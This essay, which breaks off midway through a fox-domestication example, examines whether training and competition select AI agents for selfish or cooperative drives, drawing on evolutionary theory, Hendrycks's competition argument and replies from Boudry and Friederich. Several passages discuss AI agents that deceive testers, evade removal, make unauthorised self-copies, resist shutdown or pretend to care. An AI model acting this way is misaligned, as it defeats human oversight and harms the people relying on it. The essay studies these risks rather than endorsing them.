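# Which selection pressures give trained agents self-interested drives, and which give them cooperative ones

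## Two meanings of selfishness, and how training selects

A selection pressure is anything in an environment that makes some variants of a thing more common over time and others rarer. Biologists use the idea to explain animal behaviour, including why some animals help others even when doing so harms them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to trained agents, since training keeps and strengthens some of an agent's behaviours and discards others, much as natural selection and animal breeding do. They disagree about whether a given kind of training will tend to favour behaviours that serve the agent or behaviours that benefit other agents and people. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish", which biologists apply to the effects of a behaviour and most people apply to the motive.

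### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

An agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions. A robot's controller is an agent, and so is a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text) when it answers questions or operates software. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Usually, a neural network computes a probability for each available action, using many adjustable numbers called its weights.

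Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring procedure assigns the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward actions more likely. Only the algorithm uses the reward, so the agent need not know about it or want it. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models during post-training, after the model has learned to predict text. According to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, it has worked best at this stage on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a reward is easy to define.

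Repeated reward can amplify small chance differences between answers into large differences between models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on 2,400 prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to go by. The algorithm then made answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the rest less likely. Zhong ran the training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed. Some claimed human-like feelings, and one filled its answers with praise for its own "complete and well-structured draft". Zhong describes this as a toy project, and most developers use firmer criteria for scoring.

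*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a formula for the size of each adjustment under policy gradient, a standard family of reinforcement-learning methods, in the simple case of two-player games. The adjustment to each action equals the action's current probability times its expected reward minus the policy's average reward, with the subtraction done first. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between action A, which earns 4, and action B, which earns 2. The average reward is 3, so the adjustment is 0.5 × (4 − 3) = +0.5 for A and 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5 for B.

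This formula is almost the same as the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its current share multiplied by the gap between its fitness and the average fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats an agent as a weighted mixture of policies and shows that the weights follow the replicator equation exactly if training uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities. Standard gradient training follows a distorted version of the same path. It still concentrates on the policies with the highest reward, but it does not preserve the ratios among equally good policies. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) recounts that Bernasconi and colleagues formally established the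 link between standard policy gradient and the replicator equation. Such results mostly cover symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs.

### Whether training counts as selection

The resemblance goes beyond one formula. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and a population that meets them will evolve by natural selection:

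- Variation: individuals differ in form or behaviour.
- Differential success: variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in their success.

Lewontin pointed out that these conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission could satisfy them as well as genetic inheritance. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

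Reinforcement learning appears to meet Lewontin's conditions. An agent that samples its actions at random produces variation, and reward makes some variants more successful than others. Each update changes the network only slightly, so most behaviour carries over from one version to the next, as in heredity. Some of the variation comes from earlier training. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning in post-training amplifies behaviours the model had already learned in pretraining, when it was learning to predict text. Selection also happens on a larger scale, as companies copy and build on some models and retire others. The textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* argues that AI development as a whole probably meets the same conditions.

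It is harder to say what the variants are inside a single network, which contains no separate organisms. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, adopts the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation within an AI that influences its actions. On this view, training selects among patterns by giving some more influence and others less.

Philosophers have also found gaps in Lewontin's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* credits Samir Okasha with finding one of these gaps. A trait might not spread even if parents with it have more offspring on average and offspring resemble their parents on average, because the parents with many offspring might be the ones who fail to pass it on. For the trait to spread, a parent's success must be positively linked to the trait as it appears in the offspring. Similarly, rewarding an agent for a behaviour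 achieves little if the update does not lead the agent to repeat that behaviour later.

A variant's fitness in a training process is how much the process copies or strengthens it relative to other variants. Under the definition in Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, a variant's share of the next population equals its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. If a variant makes up half the population and has a fitness of 4 where the average is 3, its descendants will make up 1/2 × 4/3, or two thirds, of the next population. Reward and fitness often go together in reinforcement learning, but a model that earned high reward in training has low fitness at the larger scale if its developer then deletes it.

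### Selfish in effect and selfish in motive

Biologists classify social behaviour by how it affects the fitness of the actor and the recipient. The classification below comes from *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), which builds on the work of the biologist William Hamilton.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
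| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 unit of fitness and gives the recipient 3. The helping is altruism if the recipient never returns the favour, but mutual benefit if the recipient later returns it at the same cost, because each then gains 2 overall. West and colleagues therefore count costs and benefits over a lifetime. Vampire bats, which feed blood to hungry companions, may be an example of mutual benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, the bats are more likely to share with others that have recently shared with them, so a bat that shares may be better off in the long run.

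West and colleagues also use "cooperation" only for behaviour that selection has favoured at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephants help dung beetles by producing dung, but this is not cooperation because selection did not favour it for that benefit.

None of these labels depends on what the actor wants. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's. Sterile worker ants are about as altruistic in this sense as an organism can be, because they leave no offspring and spend their lives raising the queen's, though they presumably have no intentions at all. Motivational altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake, regardless of the effect on fitness.

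Feeding a child raises the parent's own fitness, because fitness counts surviving offspring, so the behaviour is self-serving in the evolutionary sense (strictly, it falls under mutual benefit in the table, since the child gains too). Yet the parent may want only that the child be well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* credits this point to Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who argued that natural selection might well give parents such desires. So we cannot infer a selfish motive from the fact that selection favoured a behaviour. We also cannot infer a kind motive from a helpful effect. A mother bear risks her life for her cubs, but the encyclopedia's entry on altruism points out that calling this altruism in the broad sense does not imply that she acts for their sake.

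Philosophers distinguish between instrumental and ultimate desires. An agent has an instrumental desire because it believes that satisfying it will lead to something else it wants. An ultimate desire is for something the agent wants for its own sake. Motivational altruism requires an ultimate desire for another's well-being. Helping only to serve some other goal, such as a returned favour or a high reward, is instrumental cooperation. The two kinds of agent may act identically as long as helping serves that other goal. If it stops doing so and the agents know it, only the altruist still has a reason to help.

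An agent's motives might also be neither selfish nor altruistic. The desire for great works of art to survive, for example, is a desire for neither one's own good nor anyone else's. An AI agent whose only ultimate desire was to finish its assigned task would also be neither selfish nor altruistic.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz classify desires by their origin as well as their content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count an ultimate desire for another's well-being as only "non-classically" altruistic when the organism acquired it through reward learning, because the organism has the desire only as a result of having benefited from it. Any concern for others that reinforcement learning produced in an AI agent would presumably fall into the same class. The standard account, which ignores origins, seems the better guide to what an agent will do next, since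 future behaviour depends on the desires the agent has now.

### When costly helping spreads

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two agents meet once, and each decides whether to help the other. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other agent 3. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither helps, both get nothing. Both would therefore prefer mutual help to none, but each ends up 1 point better off by not helping, whatever the other does.

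Suppose selection acts on a large population in which a share p of the agents always help and the rest never do. If partners meet at random, a non-helper receives 3p on average and a helper receives 3p − 1. Helpers receive 1 less at every value of p, so they eventually disappear.

The result changes if agents tend to meet others of their own type, which biologists call assortment. Suppose an agent is paired with its own type with probability r, and with a random partner otherwise. A helper then meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a non-helper meets a helper with probability (1 − r)p. The helper's average payoff is 3[r + (1 − r)p] − 1 and the non-helper's is 3(1 − r)p. The difference is 3r − 1, so helping spreads if r is greater than 1/3 and declines if r is smaller, however common helpers are to begin with.

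This is a case of Hamilton's rule, published in 1964. A helping trait spreads when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the actor and r is the relatedness between them. Hamilton first defined r by shared ancestry. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for first cousins. If the cost were 1 and the benefit 3, selection would favour helping a sibling but not a grandchild or a cousin.

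Shared ancestry is only one way to get the required association. In the 1970s Hamilton replaced his original coefficient with a more general correlation between actor and recipient. Birch, in *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton's rule*, describes relatedness as how closely two organisms resemble each other genetically, relative to two organisms picked at random from the population. More generally, r is how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same trait as the actor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that makes animals helpful and also draws them to a particular feeding ground. Helpers would then meet other helpers, and helping could spread among animals that are not close kin. Animals also don't need to recognise their relatives, since helping whoever is nearby may be enough if relatives tend to live close together.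 For AI agents, the simplest case is an agent that interacts with exact copies of itself, where r is 1 even though the copies have no family tree in the ordinary sense.

The simple form of the rule assumes that the cost and benefit of helping are the same whoever the partner is, as in the example above, where helping always costs 1 and gives 3. The same encyclopedia entry also uses payoffs for which the cost does depend on the partner: two altruists get 11 each, two selfish agents get 5 each, and a selfish agent paired with an altruist gets 20 while the altruist gets 0. By the same steps, altruism spreads when rare only if r exceeds 5/11, or about 0.45, and keeps spreading once nearly everyone is an altruist only if r exceeds 0.6. There is no longer a single threshold, so anyone making an estimate for real agents would need to check whether costs and benefits simply add up.

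### The Price equation

Hamilton's rule covers one kind of trait. The population geneticist George Price found a more general relation, which holds for any trait that one can measure. In words, the total change in a trait's average equals a part due to selection plus a part due to transmission. In symbols:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its fitness, w̄ is the average fitness, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value over one generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait also have higher fitness. The last term is the fitness-weighted average difference in trait value between offspring and their parents. Frank derives the equation in a few lines. He starts with the new average minus the old one, adds and subtracts the average the descendants would have if each had inherited its ancestor's value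 exactly, and regroups the terms.

Four agents, two helpers (z = 1) and two non-helpers (z = 0), each start with a fitness of 2 and meet in pairs. As before, helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Average fitness is 3 in every row of the table below.

| Pairing | Helper's fitness | Non-helper's fitness | Selection part | Transmission part | Share of helpers afterwards |
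|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helper with a non-helper | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Like with like | 4 | 2 | +0.5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Like with like, but a quarter of helpers' offspring lose the trait | 4 | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1/2 |

The change in the share of helpers is the sum of the two parts divided by 3. In the last row, selection favours helping as strongly as in the row above, but faulty copying cancels the gain. Someone who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that there was no selection.

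Researchers disagree about how much the Price equation explains. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have called it the equivalent of a tautology, which can fool people into thinking they have built a model when they have not. Frank accepts that it is a tautology in the sense of a mathematical equivalence, but replies that much useful mathematics expresses the same thing in another form. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the equation's terms describe causes only if one adds substantive assumptions about what causes what. The equation alone cannot predict whether a training process will produce helpful agents, because someone must first measure or model the covariance.

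Biologists also use the equation to split selection into within-group and between-group parts, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends it to learning algorithms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework with a related aim, measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Four positions

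Four positions on AI agents draw on these ideas. The competition view holds that rivalry among AI systems and their developers will favour agents that propagate themselves at the expense of others. The breeding view holds that selection will favour agents that are helpful to humans, because humans set the criteria and control the copying, as they do with domestic animals. The fitness-seeking view holds that training favours agents that aim at being selected, or at something close to it such as reward, and that these agents will help others only where helping serves that aim. The shared-gains view holds that selection has no fixed tendency towards selfishness or cooperation, and that cooperation spreads where enough of the benefit from helping returns to the helpers or to others who carry the same trait.

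## The case that competition will make AI agents self-interested

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, is an influential early argument that competition will make AI agents self-interested. Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if nobody designs them to be.

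### Hendrycks's two premises

The first premise starts from Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different uses. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some systems spread further than others because people adopt the ones that work well and drop the rest. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Chrome spread because it had features users wanted, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Chrome. He holds that selection needs only some resemblance between successive versions, not biological reproduction. Simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* offer a proof of concept for that claim.

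Meeting these conditions isn't enough to make the case, because a herd of dairy cows meets them too, and farmers control which of the cows' traits spread. Hendrycks also has to show that competition will weaken human control over which traits spread in AI. He expects companies that hand more work to AI to outcompete those that hand over less. A firm might at first give its advertising system detailed instructions and check the results. After a year without mistakes, it might just ask for a new campaign, and later give the system a bank account and the power to hire staff. Armies face a harsher choice. In one of his hypothetical cases, leaders may well accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons by giving AI more autonomy, because they expect certain defeat if they refuse and the enemy does not.

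People are still choosing in these cases, but Hendrycks thinks that their rivals largely determine what they choose. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and says that nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection. This is probably the most contestable step in his argument, because products that harm their buyers also do worse in competition. Competition can therefore narrow people's choices without making their preferences irrelevant. He accepts that the strength of the pressure is an open question, but expects it to be strong if AI systems are numerous and varied, adapt quickly and face intense economic or international rivalry.

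Hendrycks supports the second premise with an example from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon disappear. He expects something similar among AI agents. If one agent follows the rule "never break the law" and another follows "don't get caught breaking the law", the second has all the first agent's options and more, so it should do better whenever it could gain from an undetected offence. Likewise, people will switch off systems that are easy to remove more often than systems their daily operations depend on, so the second kind will become more common.

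### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, as behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, including by favouring its own kind. An AI system that automates a job and leaves a worker unemployed can be selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a worker.

The definition also counts some sacrifices as selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is an evolutionary altruist, but Hendrycks points out that the bee's relatives carry much of the same genetic information, so the sting is selfish at the level of that information. For the same reason, he often calls AI systems selfish if they are altruistic towards other AI systems but not towards humans.

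This broad definition makes the second premise easier to defend but less alarming. If selfishness is whatever increases an agent's own spread, selection favours it almost by definition. A translation program that spread because it translated well would count as selfish, even though its users gained too. The danger to people comes from behaviour that spreads at their expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, uses this narrower sense, describing selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans".

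### Why the biological routes to cooperation might leave humans out

Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate would also lead AI systems to cooperate with people. One is reciprocity. If helping a person lowers an AI system's fitness by 1 unit, a returned favour that raises it by 3 makes helping worthwhile, but one that raises it by only 0.5 does not, however reliably the person returns favours. Hendrycks expects human favours to lose their value as AI systems surpass us, and notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. When that happens depends on what people still control, though. As long as they own the computers and decide which models run, they can reward a helpful system by keeping it in use.

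Kin selection looks even less promising for humans. Helping could easily spread among copies of the same AI agent, but an AI system and a person have no comparable relationship. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we would not like them to treat us as we treat cows. (He states Hamilton's rule backwards, but the correct version supports his conclusion.)

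Group selection favours groups whose members help one another, but such groups can be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are. Hendrycks doubts that mixed groups of humans and AI systems would outcompete groups of AI systems alone, unless the humans added something.

Hendrycks argues that the hope that more intelligent AI systems will be more moral rests on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems will act on them. He thinks any of these might be true, but that it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all three. He puts more hope in well-designed training incentives, artificial consciences that block harmful actions, and alliances of AI systems that restrain any system trying to seize power.

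### Evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made the strongest recent version of the case in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

Some of the ingredients already exist. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes several of the paper's examples. EvoPrompt, a research tool, improves the instructions people give a language model by repeatedly varying them and keeping the versions that work best. Developers also pass on useful changes by merging models or adding small trained modules to them.

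Evolution of this kind could be much faster than evolution in animals. An AI system could write what it had learned into its next version, whereas animals do not inherit the skills their parents learned. It could also borrow code from unrelated systems, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that supplies them, instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

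Müller and colleagues distinguish between two scenarios in which AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as they do with livestock. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Whatever gets copied and stays running becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it. They predict that cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation will arise reliably in an ecosystem, and they consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but he thinks AI is still far from going feral.

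Real systems may not fall neatly on one side of this distinction. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find it useful but argue that regulators cannot act on it without a reproducible way to measure how evolvable a system has become.

### What digital organisms evolved

Much of the evidence about ecosystems comes from small computer programs. More than 30 years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs copied themselves with occasional errors. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other measure of success.

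According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs spread first because they replicated faster. Parasites then evolved that could not reproduce without using other programs, but stayed small by skipping the demanding work of copying. Some hosts evolved immunity, and hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Groups of cooperating programs also appeared, although The Brighter Side of News adds that cheats later invaded them.

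Parasites arise in other digital systems too. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started with a hand-designed program that copied other programs and occasionally made mistakes. Short parasites appeared almost immediately, because a short program takes less time to copy. Such parasites would drive the whole population extinct unless compartments or spatial patterns kept them in check. This separation can produce assortment, because programs that copy others become more likely to meet each other.

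These programs had no motives, so the experiments support only a claim about evolutionary selfishness. They are good evidence that exploitation can arise without a designer, but so did cooperation in Tierra. Ray built Tierra as an open competition, so his results suggest what might happen if AI systems came to compete in that way, but they are little evidence of whether AI systems will.

### Why imperfect control selects for escape

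Attempts to remove unwanted variants can make the remaining ones harder to remove. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presents this as one of the main warnings in the paper by Szathmáry, who works at the centre, and his co-authors. Imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from it. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics in this way, and insects have evolved resistance to pesticides.

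Suppose that 1% of the AI systems in a population can evade removal. In each round, inspectors remove 90% of the ordinary systems but only 10% of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply until the population returns to its original size. The evasive share rises from 1% to about 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. Stricter inspection can make this worse. If inspectors removed 99% of the ordinary systems but still only 10% of the evasive ones, the evasive share would reach about 48% after one round.

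Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to deception. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because some people behave well only when they might get caught. Volkswagen's engineers installed software that lowered cars' emissions only during official tests. An AI agent that could tell when it was being tested might similarly pass and then behave differently after release.

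Resistant insects breed by themselves, but a developer who discovers an evasive model can delete it and return to an earlier version. Removing evasive models therefore selects for evasion only if some go unnoticed and people, or the systems themselves, copy them. This helps explain why, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

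Their paper also gives a reason why breeding could fail with AI even though it has worked with animals. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farm, but developers select AI systems for greater intelligence, which could help a system deceive people or escape their control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and such tests can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 independent trials would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

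Breeding could then give way to an ecosystem. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and might then use that leverage to gain further abilities, including copying themselves with variations. In their April paper, they accepted that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, but by July they were citing experiments in which AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit prompting or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They say that these abilities did not come from evolution but could allow it to begin. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The principle gives a reason to prepare for the ecosystem scenario but does not make it more likely.

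### How this differs from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive and gain resources, because it could rarely achieve the goal otherwise. An AI agent whose only goal was to prove theorems would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown and acquire more computers.

This claim applies even to a single agent, if it has goals and enough foresight to see what would serve them. The argument from selection needs a population of variants, but none of them needs goals. Tierra's parasites spread without planning to. A system that people find difficult to remove may outlast its rivals even if it has no internal representation of its own survival.

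The two arguments can also lead to different predictions about behaviour. Hendrycks notes that selfishness in his sense does not always involve self-preservation or the pursuit of power. An agent might increase its fitness by giving resources to new agents similar to itself, or even by sacrificing itself for them. The theorem-prover would have no reason to do either unless it led to more theorems. Hendrycks also thinks that an AI system with an extreme goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would fare badly against rivals without such a goal.

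Giving an AI agent the right goals might be enough to stop it from seeking power in harmful ways, but Hendrycks would still worry about people's safety, because other developers could build less scrupulous agents that would outcompete it.

The arguments overlap because the same behaviour can help an agent achieve its goals and help it spread. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) lists self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as useful for propagating information. In his 2023 paper, he goes further and predicts "fitness convergence". He argues that if AI systems could edit their own values, those that came to value their own fitness above everything else would outcompete the rest, leaving systems that are selfish in motive as well as in effect.

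### Objections from human choice

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when biology and economics have so many. He wanted a model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Some users might want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen doubts that most would, since few people try to hire ruthless employees. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's pay to results when nobody can fully observe its effort. If AI systems shirked completely despite such contracts, people might stop investing in them, which would itself be a form of selection.

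In a very simple model, helping lowers an AI system's fitness by 1 unit and gives its user a benefit of 3. Users copy systems according to the benefit they believe they received, so an apparent benefit of 3 adds 3 to a system's fitness. A real helper therefore gains 2 overall. A fake helper avoids the loss of 1, and gains 3 if it fools the user and nothing if the user notices. If users notice a share d of the fakes, a fake helper gains 3(1 − d) on average. Real helpers therefore spread if d is greater than 1/3, and fakes spread if it is smaller.

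Cowen's first assumption protects people only while they can detect enough of the fakes. Hendrycks expects detection to become harder as AI systems come to know more than their users. He points out that developers reward models for saying what people believe is true, which can encourage flattery and false statements. Contracts have a similar weakness, because they work only if the buyer can measure the results. The model also leaves out copying that does not depend on users, which is the main worry in the ecosystem scenario. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe arguments about harmful AI evolution as "largely made in the abstract" and offer a market experiment as a partial remedy.

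A commenter on Hendrycks's online summary of his paper objected to the step from evolutionary selfishness to selfish motives. People may be more likely to keep and copy AI systems that seem to care about human welfare. Real concern for people would then increase an AI system's fitness, just as parents' love for their children can increase theirs. Such a system would be selfish in the evolutionary sense but altruistic in its motives. Hendrycks does move from the evolutionary sense to the motivational one when he writes that selfish AI agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which doesn't follow from his definition of selfishness because that definition concerns effects.

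The best reply is that an AI agent could pretend to care. It could behave well when that was to its advantage and exploit people when it wasn't, which would give it more options than an agent that really cared. The commenter had two answers. First, successful pretence takes patience, awareness of one's situation and skill at deception, so developers might be able to weed out uncaring agents before they acquire these abilities. Second, an agent that really cared could also compete hard. It could use all its resources to copy itself while the rivalry lasted, then start helping people afterwards. The second answer is less comforting, because people would gain little from the agent's concern until the rivalry ended.

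The commenter also suggested that altruistic AI systems might recognise one another by reading each other's source code. They could then form groups that exclude selfish systems and might outcompete other groups. In Hamilton's rule, this would raise relatedness within the groups. It would protect people only if the systems' altruism extended to humans. The proposal also assumes that one system can read another's motives from its code. Hendrycks warns that neural networks may be too complex for humans to inspect, and they may be too complex for other AI systems as well.

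If people can't inspect whether an AI really cares about them, they can select only for signs that it does. Hendrycks notes that people may protect systems that plead not to be switched off, or that imitate a dead relative, whether or not those systems feel anything. A preference for caring AI would favour real concern if training produced it more readily than a convincing imitation, or if people could tell the two apart before deciding which systems to copy.

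## The case that human breeding selects for helpful agents

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), think Hendrycks's argument fails because it treats artificial and natural selection as much the same thing. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and people have bred most dogs to be friendly and obedient. They argue that developers, customers and regulators are now breeding AI in much the same way.

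### Darwinian spaces

The argument builds on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a 2009 book, he placed evolving populations in abstract "Darwinian spaces". The dimensions of these spaces include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether specialised cells handle reproduction, whether small changes in a trait make only small differences to fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

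Most animal populations are close to the paradigm case. Empires are further from it because they grow and compete without having distinct offspring. Most computer viruses are also further from it because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

Boudry and Friederich add some dimensions on which AI development differs from the paradigm case:

| | Paradigm natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
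| **Source of variation** | Random mutation and recombination | Partly deliberate changes by engineers |
| **Inheritance** | From a few parents | From many sources, as companies borrow each other's ideas |
| **Size of changes** | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
| **What decides which variants spread** | Survival and reproduction, with no foresight | Choices by people who can partly foresee the results |

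Their case rests mainly on the last row. The other differences do little by themselves to rule out selfishness. Bacteria, for example, often take genes from unrelated lineages yet compete fiercely, while a breeder who relies on random mutations can still decide which ones spread.

### Why directed selection weakens the link with selfishness

In the wild, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources will usually leave more descendants, whatever else it does. Selfish traits therefore evolve repeatedly in unrelated species. When people control breeding, these traits spread only if they suit the breeder. A dog that attacks people may leave no descendants, because its owners often put it down or stop it from breeding.

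Suppose again that helping a person lowers an agent's fitness by 1 unit and raises the person's by 3. If the person's gain does nothing for the agent, helpers will become rarer. If a breeder copies helpers often enough to add 2 units to their fitness, they end up 1 unit ahead, so helping spreads. Helping is then no longer evolutionary altruism, because it increases the helper's own fitness overall. The agents could have any motive that leads to the behaviour the breeder wants.

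Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His premise that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions uses a broad meaning that includes breeding, but his conclusion that selfish agents will win needs a narrower one, in which nobody guides the selection.

They also consider the idea that genes are "selfish" even in domestic animals. People's liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why a cocker spaniel's genes for them spread. One could also describe those genes as tricking people into copying them, but that wouldn't make the dog any more selfish.

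Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Animals that escape and breed by themselves go feral, and AI systems would too if they copied themselves without human supervision.

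Hendrycks answers that competition takes the real choice away from the breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines and nuclear power companies also compete, yet have become much safer. Passengers want safe flights, regulators demand them, and an airline with a bad record can lose its business. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry (2025), in a shorter essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, extends the argument to arms races, since even hostile governments want weapons that obey them.

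The comparison with aviation has limits, some of which Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. AI has many more uses than aircraft, and its workings are largely opaque, whereas engineers understand how aircraft fail. People who choose an airline are themselves at risk in a crash, but a company that buys an AI agent may not be the one that suffers when the agent deceives or harms someone. The company's preferences therefore give the victim less protection.

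### What selection acts on in machine learning

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) gives another reason to doubt that training will produce a drive to survive. Biological selection acts on whole organisms, and an organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on. Selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the network's weights), architectures (the way its parts connect), training procedures and data. Developers keep the versions that perform tasks well, and the training objective does not include the system's persistence.

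Drexler also questions whether an AI product is always a single system that could have a stake in surviving. It may use dozens of models, each started on demand for a brief task. Even when there is a single system, training it to win a game does not train it to want to play.

He is describing what happens by default. He accepts that AI systems can learn to pursue goals, and even to try to preserve themselves, through reinforcement learning or by imitating people in their training text. But he thinks developers can change these learned patterns more easily than they could change a drive that a whole organism had evolved around. He worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media algorithms have done by maximising engagement.

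Drexler's contrast is clearest within a single training run. It is weaker when companies choose which models to keep, since those choices could favour a model that people found hard to replace. Drexler expects companies to choose models by how useful they are to people, so this part of his case depends on the comparison with domestic animals.

### What breeding for tameness did to foxes

An experiment on foxes shows how quickly breeding can change an animal's behaviour towards people. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began it in Siberia in 1959 to simulate domestication, using silver foxes (a dark form of the red fox) from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut took over after he died in 1985.

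The researchers observed how each fox reacted to a gloved hand. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the original foxes were fearful, aggressive or both, but a few were more inclined to explore. The researchers bred the tamest 10% or so of each generation.

Undark's *The Fox in the Time Machine* (2019) reports that after six generations, some foxes wagged their tails and begged for belly rubs. Trut recalls in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that the friendliest class, the researchers' "elite," made up 2% of the foxes in that generation. By the time she wrote, the figure was about 70%.

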